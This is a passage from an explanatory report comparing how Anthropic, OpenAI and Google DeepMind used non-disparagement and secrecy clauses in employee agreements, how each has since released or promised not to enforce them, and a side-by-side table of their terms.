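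A company that never means to enforce a clause loses little by deleting it. Under English law, it can make the deletion binding by signing a short deed, without any payment or new contract. Sending a deed to every former employee takes some administrative work. OpenAI did most of this work by email within days, though with legal defects. Anthropic had far fewer signers, so its failure to announce a general release is harder to excuse on practical grounds than its original use of a standard form.

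### The three companies side by side

Anthropic's use of non-disparagement clauses was ordinary by the standards of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The secrecy term in Nanda's agreement was less ordinary. It matched OpenAI's, but nobody has reported a similar term at DeepMind. Anthropic differs most from OpenAI in that it never threatened to take away vested equity. Anthropic's written safety exception also appears to have no equivalent in the publicly known terms of the other two companies' contracts.

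| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| When people signed | On leaving, with severance; on joining in some countries outside the US | On leaving, including after resigning | On joining, in the UK; unknown elsewhere |
| What was at stake | Severance pay, or the job offer | Vested equity for staff who held it | The job offer |
| Whether the clause was concealed | Explicitly in at least one case; total unknown | Yes | No secrecy term reported |
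| Treatment of old agreements | Secrecy lifted; promise not to enforce against safety concerns; at least one full release, total unknown | Most signers released; mutual agreements excepted, number unknown | Google says it does not enforce them against former staff; reportedly considering amendments, outcome unknown |
| What the company promises now | Any clause must allow safety concerns and disclosure of the clause | No clause in standard departure papers, under a 2024 statement; current practice unknown | No ban after leaving in new contracts; wording unknown |
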